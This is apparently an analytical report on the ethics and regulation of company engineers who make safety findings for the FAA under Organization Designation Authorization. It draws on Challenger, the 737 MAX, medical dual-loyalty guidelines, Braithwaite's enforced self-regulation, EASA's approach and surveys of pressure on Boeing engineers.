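Davis's best-known example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because its engineers feared that cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, managers at two NASA centres challenged the analysis and argued that the recommendation amounted to new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, had supported his engineers, but he changed his mind after a more senior executive told him to think as a manager instead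 of an engineer. The shuttle broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

In a 1991 article, *Thinking Like an Engineer*, Davis asked what Lund had done wrong, since he was also a manager and managers are supposed to weigh safety against other things. Davis answered by treating a code of ethics as an agreement among the members of a profession. Engineers would rather not trade away safety, but one who refuses alone may lose the job to someone more willing to comply. If all engineers follow the code, each can refuse without being a hero, because a replacement would refuse too. Lund benefited from other engineers keeping the agreement, so he owed it to them to keep it himself. Thiokol also needed an engineer's judgement from its vice-president for engineering, but that night it got another manager's judgement.

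By this reasoning, an engineer who changes roles still has the duty. A unit member who helps the design team in the morning and makes findings for the FAA in the afternoon owes the public the same concern for safety all day. The argument is weaker if the agreement does not exist in practice. Davis (1998) tested his ideas in a book that includes a study of how engineers and managers work together in ten companies. Diane Vaughan's less encouraging study of NASA in the 1980s found that engineers drew their loyalty, satisfaction and identity from their employer, not their profession. If a manager can take a rejected report to another engineer who will sign it, the code gives little protection to the engineer who refused.

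### Doctors who serve two masters

Medicine has a longer literature on the same problem, in which health professionals have one loyalty to the patient and another to a third party, such as an employer, an insurer or the state. It developed partly because South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission documented how health professionals had been complicit in, or silent about, torture under apartheid. An international working group then spent two years writing guidelines, published as Physicians for Human Rights' *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002).

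*A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings* (Suh, Robinson and Kaplan, 2025) describes these conflicts as more common and starker in prisons, military detention and involuntary psychiatric care, where patients cannot leave, than elsewhere. Under the 2002 guidelines, a prison doctor must not give in to authorities who want a hunger striker force-fed. Military doctors should report to other health professionals, not to the officers who run operations, and should agree in advance how they will report abuses.

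The closest match to a unit member is the company doctor, whom the employer pays while other people bear the risk. The guidelines forbid such doctors to sacrifice a health objective merely to save the company money. A doctor who finds a hazard should tell management first and, if management does nothing, report it to an outside body, even if that means disclosing commercial secrets. The guidelines also warn that managers often clean up a workplace when they know an inspection is coming, and that company doctors must not help create a false impression of safety.

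The guidelines allow less than complete loyalty to the patient in some cases, provided that the balancing of interests is fair, open and consistent with human rights. A doctor who assesses a disability claim may write a report that costs the claimant money, and most people accept this because a fair decision needs objective evidence. A unit member resembles this assessor more than a family doctor, since the job is to be accurate, not to take sides.

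The working group thought doctors were often too weak to resist on their own, so many of its remedies change the institution instead of appealing to the individual.

| Remedy for doctors | Would it suit unit members? |
|---|---|
| Report to someone outside the institution that creates the pressure | Yes, but an ODA administrator is still a company employee |
| Draw the salary from an independent source | Yes, if the FAA paid members, perhaps from a fee on manufacturers |
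| Rotate out of the post periodically | Poorly, since it wastes knowledge of the product |
| Remove contract terms that silence the professional | Yes, at little cost |
| Provide an independent ombudsman and source of advice | Yes |
| Tell the person examined whom the doctor is working for | No, since passengers cannot choose another engineer |

Independent pay would be the biggest change, because it would remove much of the manager's leverage without moving the engineer. Rotation would weaken engineers' attachment to their employer, but they would lose the inside knowledge that justifies delegation. The working group conceded that rotation is difficult in workplaces and suggested balancing industry doctors with others who work for government or workers' organisations. In aviation, this would mean having company engineers and FAA staff work on the same findings.

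### Whether a conflicted engineer should sign

Some critics consider the conflict disqualifying. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX says that Boeing's unit members have inherent conflicts of interest. In 2017, before the crashes, unions representing FAA staff objected that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a for-profit company will always make appropriate findings when it has a lot of money at stake.

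The committee's examples involve silence more often than false statements. A fault in one sensor could make MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, push the aeroplane's nose down. In 2013 a Boeing unit member approved describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, after staff worried that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. But Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS.

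A conflict of interest makes an engineer's judgement less reliable than it would otherwise be, but not necessarily less reliable than anyone else's. Someone with no stake may know much less about the product. Moving the finding into government does not remove the pressure either. *Repentance as Rebuke* (Dekker, Layson and Woods, 2022) describes the most experienced safety engineer in the FAA's Seattle office, who had no part in assessing MCAS until after the first crash. He said that junior staff at the agency could give an opinion when asked but otherwise had to "sit down and shut up". An engineer should therefore be disqualified when a less conflicted person could judge about as well. The Senate Commerce Committee reported one such case, in which a Mr Kucera had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. He thought this crossed a line, and he was right, because a colleague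 could have run the tests.

The more common view is that the conflict is acceptable if the parties disclose and manage it. The NSPE code follows this approach in part by requiring engineers to disclose any conflict that could influence their judgement, or appear to. Herkert and colleagues want companies to strengthen their internal ethics processes and respond seriously to anonymous complaints, and professional societies to do more to support engineers. They note that Boeing has since had its lead engineers report primarily to the chief engineer instead of business managers.

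Disclosure adds little here, since the FAA already knows who employs the unit members and passengers have no say. The argument therefore depends on managing the conflict of interest, and that management can weaken without anyone intending it. According to the House committee, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA employees were overseeing some 1,500 unit members.

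Dekker and colleagues argue that if an engineer needs moral courage simply to do the job, the system has already failed. Engineers also tend to adopt the company's goals as their own rather than experience them as outside pressure, and they take pride in solving a problem within the budget. A complaints channel may therefore go unused because nobody sees anything to complain about. These are strong objections to safeguards that wait for an engineer to speak up, but much weaker ones to back-checks on a random sample or to the FAA's keeping the hardest findings, because neither depends on the engineer noticing a problem.

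Speaking up may not be enough. In a 2015 email, a Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor, and a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his supervisors about the seals six months before the *Challenger* launch. *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics* blames both disasters, along with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and General Motors' faulty ignition switches, partly on organisations that failed to act on employees' concerns.

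Defenders of delegation sometimes argue that the engineer's duties don't really conflict, because the employer needs true findings too. By 2020 Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, and it had fired its chief executive. An engineer who had stopped the design would have served the company loyally. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks loyalty to an employer means giving it the findings it wants.

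The long-run interests that a company shares with the public are a poor answer to Davis, whose test is whether an interest tends to distort judgement, not whether the distortion would be good for the company. During development, Boeing's managers reportedly rejected design changes that would prolong certification or require more pilot training. They may have believed that they were serving the company. *Leadership, Engineering and Ethical Clashes at Boeing* (Englehardt, Werhane and Newton, 2021) argues that such disasters sometimes arise from complicated organisational circumstances without deliberate wrongdoing. Shared long-run interests give a company a reason to set up independent checks, but the checks are still needed.

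### Blame when many people sign

*The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters* (2019), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, tentatively concludes that someone at Boeing acted unethically in approving the 737 MAX for sale. Working out who is harder, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Herkert and colleagues list four decisions that mattered: moving the engines, using software to mask the effect on handling, relying on one sensor, and not properly informing or training pilots. They think some of these decisions were so misguided that a competent engineer should have foreseen the consequences without knowing the whole picture, even though each decision involved many people.

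Delegated findings solve part of this problem because each one has a named signer. But each signature covers so little that several unit members could each sign a defensible finding about one part of a system while nobody examined how the parts would behave together. Each engineer would have met the duty attached to the signature, but the broader duty to the public also includes asking who is checking the whole system.

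A unit member owes the FAA and the public a careful, honest finding, and owes the employer competent work and prompt reports of bad news, but never a favourable finding. Anyone who helped produce the evidence should step aside if someone else can judge it. The company and the FAA owe the engineer working conditions in which honesty does not take courage. Ethical argument can establish these duties, but it cannot show how often engineers meet theirs or what would make them do so more often. The medical working group was pessimistic about relying on codes, and judged that efforts to strengthen them had "only marginally succeeded".

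### Ethics training that each company writes for its own staff

Congress passed a requirement in 2024 that unit members receive ethics training, and the FAA put it into effect on 2 March 2026 with Notice N 8100.20. New unit members must complete the course within 60 business days of appointment and again every year. The company must stop anyone who has not completed it from acting for the FAA until they do.

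The course must cover:

- the unit member's professional obligations, including using the same care as the FAA would, staying within the authorised functions, keeping up technical skills, and showing sound judgement and integrity
- the company's own code of ethics, with the message that safety is the organisation's highest priority
- how to report safety concerns
- the ban on interference and how to report it
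- safety management systems, including the international manual on them

The list does not include conflict of interest. A company could satisfy every item without explaining that an honest engineer's judgement may lean towards the employer, or that nobody should review work they helped produce. The required message about safety also does not address the problem that engineers will learn the company's real priorities from managers who reward them for meeting the schedule. The notice requires those managers to take the course only if they are unit members or administrators.

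The FAA (2026) received 62 comments on its draft, including some from 12 of the 75 ODA holders. Most asked for fairly small changes. Several commenters wanted the FAA to write a single standard course, and some wanted training at one company to count at another, so that engineers who work for several ODA holders would not have to repeat it. The FAA refused both requests because the law requires each company's programme to cover its own procedures and because companies differ too much. These are reasonable grounds for teaching reporting procedures locally, but weaker grounds for having each company write its own account of integrity, since engineers at every company have the same duty to take the care the FAA would.

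Other commenters wanted more time or wanted the FAA to wait for the next revision of its ODA order. One called the notice unnecessary because it overlapped with existing training. The FAA conceded some overlap, since it already required training on safety reporting and interference every two years, but the law now required it annually. The FAA agreed to clarify what "annually" and "code of ethics" meant. No commenter in the FAA's summary objected that a company with an interest in the findings would write the ethics course for the people who make them. FAA staff review each course, but they check it against the list of required topics.

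The training would change conduct only if it affected the engineer's decision to report a fault. It might raise the value of conscience, m in the earlier model, or make reporting seem less dangerous by explaining the protections against interference. The second effect is perhaps more plausible, because a yearly course can more easily teach an engineer whom to call than change the engineer's character.

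Herkert and colleagues want engineering education to put more emphasis on moral courage. They cite a review by Hess and Fore of 26 ethics interventions in US engineering programmes, of which only 27% aimed to develop ethical courage, confidence or commitment. That figure doesn't show how graduates later behaved. Even a course that changed students' attitudes might not help an employee whose manager is waiting for a signature.

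The FAA has an opportunity to measure the effect of these courses. Companies had 90 days to submit them, and the FAA's reviews could take the total to 194 days, so different companies started at different times in 2026. Researchers could compare unit members' findings before and after each company's start date, although companies that moved quickly may differ from the rest. The share of findings that failed a back-check would be a better measure than the number of interference reports, which could rise because of either more pressure or more willingness to report it.

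The FAA's 2025 draft would have made it easier to measure the effect of the training, because it required FAA teams to send the agency's ODA office the date on which each company's staff completed it. A commenter called this requirement redundant because those teams already check training during routine oversight, and the FAA dropped it. Anyone who wants to measure the effect will have to collect those dates separately.

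## Self-regulation designs and the rules that protect designees

Engineers who learn in an ethics course whom to call still need rules that make the call safe and worthwhile. Scholars have long studied how to design such rules for self-regulation, in which companies police themselves under some degree of state control. In 1982 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a version that gives a company's internal inspectors an unusually strong safeguard. His scheme is a good yardstick for the FAA's rules because it also assumes that company employees will do most of the checking.

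### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite set out the scheme in a law review article, *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), and returned to it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book he wrote with the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres. He argued that governments cannot afford enough inspectors and that rules written for a whole industry fit individual companies badly. Each company would therefore write its own rules, which the regulator would approve or send back. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence, just as if the government had written it. A compliance group inside the company would do most of the inspecting, and government inspectors would mainly check whether the group was doing its job.

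Managers could still overrule the compliance group, but the head of the group would then have a legal duty to tell the regulator and would commit an offence by failing to do so.

Suppose the head of the group decides that a wing bracket needs another test, and a programme manager refuses because the test would delay deliveries. The manager can insist, but the head must then report the refusal to the regulator, which may send an inspector. Most managers would probably rather run the test. The duty to report also protects the head, since colleagues are less likely to see a report as disloyal if the law requires it. In the earlier incentive model, the duty raises the personal risk of staying silent and lowers the risk of reporting.

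Braithwaite admitted that companies might write rules that helped them evade the purpose of the law, and that no compliance group would ever be fully independent of the company that paid it. The duty to report to the regulator applies only when someone overrules the group, so a company can avoid it by appointing a head who never asks for anything inconvenient.

### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

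Braithwaite's inspectors have to be able to tell good checking from bad. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, doubts that regulators of complex machines can do this by examining the machines. In *Trust and Technology* (2010), a study of how the FAA certifies aircraft designs, he argues that more staff or better intentions would not remove the limits on what the agency can know.

To apply a rule that an engine must survive swallowing birds, someone has to decide how many birds to use, how heavy they should be, how fast they should hit the engine, and whether the test resembles what happens in flight. Engineers answer such questions partly with tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and cannot fully write down. The people with the most tacit knowledge are usually those who built the engine. Downer concludes that the FAA therefore delegates the technical questions and judges how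 far it can trust the people who answer them.

If he is right, much of the FAA's dependence on manufacturers comes from the nature of the work, not from weakness or capture by industry. Dual loyalty would also be a more serious problem, because a regulator that judges people needs to see how they behave when the answer is inconvenient, and the employer controls much of what the regulator sees.

Downer's argument works best for questions at the limits of current knowledge. It explains the 737 MAX less well, because recognizing the danger of letting the flight-control software MCAS depend on one sensor didn't require rare expertise. Many FAA specialists lacked a full and current description of MCAS, which Boeing could have given them. Some of the barrier Downer describes is therefore missing information, which a regulator can demand.

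The FAA has nevertheless moved further towards judging companies. According to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a news item from a trade association for aviation businesses, the current ODA order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees. FAA staff score each company's culture, delegated work and habit of correcting faults to decide how closely to watch it. The FAA keeps the scoring questions and their weights in an internal document.

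FAA staff also rate the risk of each delegated function by multiplying severity by likelihood, and they measure likelihood by the number of corrective actions the company has not yet carried out. The FAA sensibly wants to reward companies that fix problems quickly, but a company whose engineers don't report problems has few on record to fix, so it could look as safe as a company with few faults. FAA inspections can expose the difference, but the order no longer requires FAA engineers to carry out any of them on site.

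### Approving the people who sign

In October 2018 Congress told the FAA to delegate in full every function in a company's approved manual, and to restrict a function only if a later inspection showed that safety required it. Congress removed that instruction in a December 2020 act, after the two 737 MAX crashes, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The same act gave the FAA a say over new unit members, and the choice of members matters a great deal if the agency has to judge people.

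The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* requires the FAA to set minimum qualifications for these members. The FAA must consider whether a candidate is technically proficient, knows the relevant design rules and safety principles, and has no recent record of serious enforcement action. The candidate must also have the "good moral character" that the FAA requires of airline pilots. The agency had 18 months to review existing unit members at makers of large airliners against these standards, and it may not return the power to approve members to a company. Twice a year until September 2028, it must brief Congress on how quickly it decides and why it rejected any candidates.

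None of these criteria concerns independence. A candidate who owns company shares, or whose bonus depends on deliveries, could satisfy all of them, although the separate regulation on conflicting duties might cover the bonus. Elsewhere in the 2020 act, Congress demanded more independence from an expert panel that would spend about nine months reviewing the makers of large airliners than it did from the people who sign findings. Panel members had to disclose any financial interest that they, their spouses or their dependants held in the industry. The panel's lawyer could not have worked for the company under review in the previous ten years.

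The rules differ because applying the panel's rules to unit members would exclude nearly every employee and so end delegation. The FAA could still ask candidates about shares and bonuses, and use the answers to decide which findings to make itself.

The act also requires the FAA to assign an adviser to each unit member who makes findings at the largest manufacturers, to keep in regular contact with the engineer and monitor the work. An FAA memo of October 2021 applied this requirement to engineers and flight-test staff at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. The memo is listed in the FAA's *Crosswalk*, a guide to how older policies fit into the current order. Advisers may protect engineers better than a complaints procedure, because an engineer who already speaks to someone at the FAA every month can mention a worry without making a formal accusation.

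### What counts as interference

The oldest current protection is 14 CFR 183.57(c), a regulation that requires every company with an ODA to ensure that neither conflicting duties nor "other interference" affects the delegated work of its unit members. The regulation does not define interference.

In 2020 Congress made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with unit members and made those supervisors personally liable. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* covers only companies that make transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners. It defines interference as either duties outside the unit that conflict with a member's duties in it, or "blatant or egregious" words or conduct, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think the supervisor intended as improper influence.

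These definitions cover some forms of pressure much better than others:

- A manager who threatens to move an engineer to another site unless she approves the bracket has clearly interfered.
- A manager who gives her so much design work that she has one afternoon to review the bracket has probably interfered too. The FAA holds that conflicting duties count whatever the manager intended.
- A manager who reminds her pleasantly every morning that the whole programme is waiting for the bracket has probably not broken the law, because nothing about this is blatant. It might still count as "other interference" under the regulation.
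- If she refuses and a colleague gets the next promotion, she will find it very hard to show that one event caused the other.

The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024), a notice on carrying out the ban, applies the protections to all ODA holders and interprets them broadly. It omits "blatant or egregious" when it paraphrases the definition of interference, and it counts reprisals as interference, including a change to the pay, duties, work location or employment of someone who reported a concern or considered doing so. This broad reading helps an engineer in a complaint against the company, but the FAA cannot use a notice to widen a personal penalty that Congress tied to narrower wording. The list of reprisals also has a gap, since withholding a pay rise is not obviously a change in pay.

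The 2020 act extended the federal aviation whistleblower law to aircraft manufacturers. An employee punished for reporting a suspected safety violation has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. This remedy is stronger than anything in the ODA rules, but it comes after the harm, and many engineers would not want to litigate against a company where they hope to keep working.

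### What happens to a report of interference

Each company must survey every unit member anonymously once a year about unreported interference. At any time, a unit member or another employee can also make an ordinary report, which starts a series of deadlines. The table shows these deadlines in calendar days from when the company receives the report, assuming each party takes all the time it is allowed.

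| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 business days | The company sends the FAA team that oversees it a summary, the available evidence and its first steps |
| Day 30 | An ODA administrator finishes the investigation, unless the FAA team allows more time |
| Day 45 | The company sends its conclusion and, if it found interference, the causes and remedies |
| Day 75 | The FAA team proposes to accept or reject the company's report |
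| Day 105 | The Interference Review Team, a separate group within the FAA's safety organisation, agrees or disagrees |
| Day 120 | The FAA gives the company its final position |

If the FAA rejects the report, its team either sets out what the company must do next or asks for a meeting within another 15 days. The process can therefore take four months or more, and the procedure does not require anyone to set aside the disputed finding in the meantime. If another unit member signs for the bracket in the second week, the bracket may be flying before the FAA decides whether a manager interfered.

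The early notice to the FAA is the best feature of the design. The agency learns of a complaint within two business days, so the company cannot hide it, and the FAA can compare the company's first account with its final one. The company must also send the FAA a yearly summary of all reports, including those it dismissed.

The weakest feature is that the company investigates itself. The ODA administrator who leads the investigation is an employee and may have to question a more senior manager. The procedure makes no exception for complaints about the administrator, although a company with several administrators could choose another. The reasons for starting with the company are that it has the emails and the witnesses and can discipline the manager at once, and that the FAA has few people to spare. Congress also wrote this order into the law, so the agency could not simply reverse it for the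 makers of transport-category aeroplanes.

A unit member may also report interference directly to the FAA team or to a hotline, but the FAA can then ask the company to investigate, and the company's 30 days begin when it receives that request. Unit members at makers of transport-category aeroplanes must by law also report interference to their own company. An engineer who fears the company can therefore tell the FAA first but should not expect to keep the company from being involved.

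Under the U.S. Code, neither the company nor the FAA may forbid unit members to contact FAA staff or seek their advice, and every company's manual must tell members that they may do so. The notice still lets a company set a preferred route for questions, starting with colleagues, and a process for sharing the FAA's answers internally so that all members receive similar guidance. Both are reasonable ways to run a technical department, but they mean that an engineer who calls the FAA about a sensitive file may have to explain the call to colleagues.

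### From temporary notices to a permanent order

The FAA took more than 20 months to turn the 2020 act into a working procedure. It asked for comments on a draft in February 2022 (FAA, 2022), and the first notice, N 8100.17, took effect that September. N 8100.18 replaced it a year later, in 2023, and N 8100.19 followed in 2024.

The first notice, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022), required the FAA team to review an investigation only when the company had concluded that no interference took place, and no second group checked the team's view. The 2023 notice added the Interference Review Team to make sure that the facts support any conclusion of no interference. The 2024 notice requires the FAA team to review every final report and to tell the agency's ODA office every quarter how many complaints it received, even if there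 were none. These added reviews can take up to 45 days beyond day 75, when the process could end under the first notice.

Other changes favoured the company. Under the first notice, an anonymous answer that pointed to unreported interference led to a full investigation with all the usual deadlines. The FAA later called this requirement an error and removed it, so a company now only has to evaluate the answers, and the FAA team looks at the results once a year. One argument for the change is that an investigator can do little with an accusation that names nobody, and pressing for details could reveal who made it. But the anonymous question is meant to find interference that people are too frightened to report, and the company now has less obligation to follow up on their answers.

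The FAA had also described the unit in 2022 as "an independent entity within the organization" when it exercises delegated functions. By 2024 the agency described it as a defined group of people who perform those functions. The newer wording is more accurate, because the law describes an ODA unit as working under the company's supervision.

The current order, issued on 1 October 2025, makes most of this permanent. It covers the prevention of interference, communication with the FAA, approval of unit members and the assignment of advisers. The FAA received 114 comments on the draft, some from 18 ODA holders, and most were supportive, according to the Federal Register notice. The final version calls the yearly question a "solicitation" instead of a "survey", to match the notice. FAA teams must now take training on interference.

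The FAA lists N 8100.19 as only partly incorporated into the order and still in force for the Interference Review Team. However, the notice has a cancellation date of 7 September 2025, more than three weeks before the order appeared. The FAA's web page for the notice lists it as active, which suggests that the agency still means to use the team. But the team's review does the most to stop a company from clearing itself, so it should have a firmer basis than a notice past its cancellation date.

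The yearly check on how each company handles interference has a similar problem. The notice required the FAA team to record this check in an annual supervision record, but the order abolished those records when it introduced risk-based reviews. Unless FAA teams keep the yearly check in some other form, a company that looks safe may go several years before anyone examines its procedure closely.

Companies had until 1 October 2026 to submit manuals that match the order, and FAA teams have until 1 January 2027 to approve them. Until then, each company follows its existing manual, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024). Those manuals should already contain an interference procedure, because the 2022 notice gave companies 90 days to propose one.

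### Fines and stronger penalties

The law sets no separate penalty amount for supervisors who interfere. It refers to the general schedule of aviation penalties, section 46301(a)(1), which caps an individual's penalty at $1,100 per violation, or about $1,900 after the 2025 inflation adjustment. Another paragraph of the same section sets a cap of $10,000, or about $17,000 after adjustment, for individuals who violate most provisions of the chapter that contains the interference ban. The ban refers only to paragraph (a)(1), so a supervisor's lawyer could argue for the lower cap.

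Either sum is small for a programme manager. Suppose a manager would earn a $50,000 bonus (an invented figure) for delivering on time, and that the FAA discovers and punishes one case of interference in five. A $17,000 fine then has an expected cost of $3,400. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would be smaller than the bonus. The risk of a public finding or of dismissal by the company would deter some managers more than the fine.

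The FAA does not appear to have announced a fine against any individual supervisor under the ban, but it has acted against companies. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a range of alleged violations. One allegation was that an employee outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Since 2024 the maximum fine for a large company has been $75,000 per violation, and the FAA can count many violations in a single case.

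The agency can also suspend or end a company's delegated authority. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this kind of arrangement, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. They argue that a regulator with a severe final penalty will seldom need to use it. The threat is credible because the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter over production quality. Losing delegated authority is a much better penalty for a company that widely tolerates interference than for a single manager's threat to a single engineer, and the individual fine that should deal with such a threat is probably too small.

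The laws and orders set out what a unit member can claim and what a supervisor risks, but not whether unit members trust the procedure enough to use it. A company with no complaints may have no interference, or its engineers may have decided that complaining is pointless, and only evidence from the engineers themselves can distinguish between these explanations. When asked for statistics on the safety and effectiveness of ODAs compared with individual engineering representatives, the FAA replied that "these metrics have not been developed".

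### What the rules leave with the employer

The company still controls pay, promotion and the choice of candidates, and it carries out the first investigation when something goes wrong. The FAA also says the company has "primary responsibility for oversight" of each unit member.

The rules limit how a company may use these powers but do not remove any of them. Senior managers must sign a promise to protect unit members from interference and acknowledge that the FAA may investigate a change to a member's pay or duties. These safeguards work best against sudden changes. If a manager cuts an engineer's pay a month after a refusal, the FAA has a dated record of the cut and an obvious reason to question it. A slightly smaller rise each year for ten years costs the engineer just as much but leaves the FAA almost nothing to investigate.

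The FAA could reduce the company's power over these engineers without paying them itself. For example, it could require the company to send it the pay and promotion history of each unit member and of similar engineers outside the unit. One engineer's record would prove little, but many records together would eventually show whether members who often refused approvals advanced more slowly than their colleagues. The company might reply, sometimes correctly, that the engineers who advanced more slowly were worse at their jobs.

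### Europe's compliance verification engineers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies heavily on company engineers but gives them a different legal status. Under Part 21 of the EU's certification rules, a company that designs airliners must be approved as a design organisation. When one of its engineers writes a document to show that a part meets a rule, a compliance verification engineer who did not write it must check and sign it. The head of the design organisation then declares to EASA that the design complies. A separate monitoring function inside the company audits whether staff follow the approved procedures.

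Compliance verification engineers sign as part of the company's own showing of compliance, not on behalf of EASA, which makes the official finding. EASA chooses which parts of the showing to examine based on how novel, complex and critical they are and how well the company has performed, and it relies on the company's work for the rest.

The European system therefore avoids dual loyalty in the legal sense, since the engineer has only one principal. It also makes the engineer's position clearer, because nobody could mistake a company's check for a public authority's decision. It addresses part of the self-review problem by forbidding engineers to verify documents they wrote, although a verifier may still have advised the author.

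None of this makes the engineer's judgement more reliable. A compliance verification engineer faces the same pressures from salary, friendships and deadlines as an American unit member, and EASA will never closely review much of the work the engineer signs. The monitoring function is independent of the design team but not of the company. In some ways the European engineer has less protection. EASA generally reviews the company's system for choosing verification engineers instead of approving each one, and Part 21 contains no personal penalty for supervisors who interfere with them. However, EU law forbids employers to penalise staff for reporting safety occurrences, and a general directive protects whistleblowers.

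Because the FAA gives the engineer a public role, a unit member who refuses to sign can tell a manager that the decision belongs to the FAA, whereas a European engineer can cite only the company's own procedures. Comparing the two sets of rules cannot show whether this advantage makes engineers refuse more often.

### When one engineer refuses and another signs

| Braithwaite's scheme | FAA | EASA |
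|---|---|---|
| The company writes rules and the regulator approves them | Yes: the procedures manual | Yes: the design organisation's handbook |
| An internal group does most of the checking | Yes, and it also makes official findings | Yes, but EASA makes the findings |
| The regulator mainly checks the group | Largely | Largely |
| Someone must tell the regulator when managers overrule the group | No, only when someone alleges interference | No specific duty |
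| Keeping quiet about it is a personal offence | No; supervisors who interfere can be fined | No |

Both systems adopt most of enforced self-regulation but leave out its main safeguard, Braithwaite's proposed duty to tell the regulator when managers overrule the compliance group. The American rules punish improper pressure, so someone has to judge how a manager behaved and often what the manager intended. Braithwaite's duty is easier to apply because it depends only on whether managers went against the group's decision.

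Suppose a unit member declines to approve the bracket report, and a manager passes it to another member, who signs it. Nobody has made a threat or added to anyone's duties, so there may be no interference to report. The second engineer may be right. But the FAA would surely want to know that two of its representatives disagreed about the same data, and the interference rules do not require anyone to tell the agency.

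The FAA could close this gap with a narrow rule. Whenever one unit member declines to approve data and another later approves the same data unchanged, the ODA administrator would have to tell the FAA within two business days and name both engineers. No report would be needed if the design team had improved the data in the meantime, because the refusal would have served its purpose. Companies would object that honest disagreements are common and that the FAA would receive too many reports. Limiting the rule to critical parts would reduce the number. If there were still too many to read, the FAA would at least know that approvals of critical parts often follow another engineer's refusal.

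## Surveys and case reports of pressure on designees

The rules against interference help only if engineers recognise pressure and are willing to report it. Surveys and interviews give some idea of how many unit members have felt pressure, and a few documented cases show how it reached them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Boeing, because regulators and Congress have examined it far more closely than any other ODA holder since the 737 MAX crashes.

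### How many unit members have felt pressure

The most quoted figure comes from a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Of the more than 520 members of Boeing's ODA who took part, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80%, or about 160 people, had been in more than one situation where they perceived "potential undue pressure". In written comments, they blamed high workloads, the schedule, and the "dual role" of engineers who were both company experts and FAA representatives. According to DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the committee's investigation, 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

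The words "perceived" and "potential" make this category broader than the interference that Congress banned four years later, and it might include a curt email about a deadline. The survey is also weak evidence about the engineers who did not answer it. The House committee put the number of Boeing unit members at about 1,500, so if Boeing invited them all, only about a third replied. The true share would be 14% if none of the others had felt pressure and 79% if all of them had. Engineers with a grievance are more likely to respond, but frightened ones may avoid a survey run by their employer. Even 14% would be about 200 engineers, too many to dismiss as a few personal disputes.

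When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39% in October 2019, he said that 97% of respondents understood the process for dealing with undue pressure. Even if that is true, an engineer can know how to file a complaint and still think it unwise. John Hamilton, a Boeing chief engineer, gave a better answer, telling the committee that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members and that the FAA had audited Boeing's follow-up and agreed with it.

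The FAA ran its own survey of Boeing's unit members between May and July 2021, and 35% raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. But WTTW News' *US Examining Boeing's Treatment of Safety-Related Employees* (2021) reports that the FAA had spoken to only 32 of about 1,400 unit members, so the 35% represents about 11 people. If the FAA chose the 32 at random, the share in the whole unit could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 52%; otherwise, the figure cannot be generalised to the unit. Comparing the 39% and 35% does not show how much had changed in five years, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

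The FAA still took the answers seriously. Ian Won, who was running its Boeing oversight office, wrote to the company that its influence over how unit members were appointed and managed left "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The agency said it would then survey the whole unit. In May 2022 Won extended Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five. One of his reasons, quoted in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), was that the FAA wanted to check for progress on interference and independence before the next renewal.

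### How a refusal can cost an engineer later

In 2020 Congress ordered an expert panel to review the makers of large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel published its conclusions in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two trade unions had run, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff.

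In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its ODA from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The panel concluded that these changes reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not remove them, particularly when managers set salaries and ranked staff for temporary layoff. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers' behaviour changed or they were given new assignments they had not asked for.

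Although their reporting lines had changed "on paper", some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones. Each engineer's company supervisor also took part in Boeing's yearly audit of the engineer's delegated work. The supervisor could therefore influence the engineer's official record as an FAA representative, as well as the engineer's pay and career. A supervisor who resented an engineer's refusal could give a slightly lower mark for judgement.

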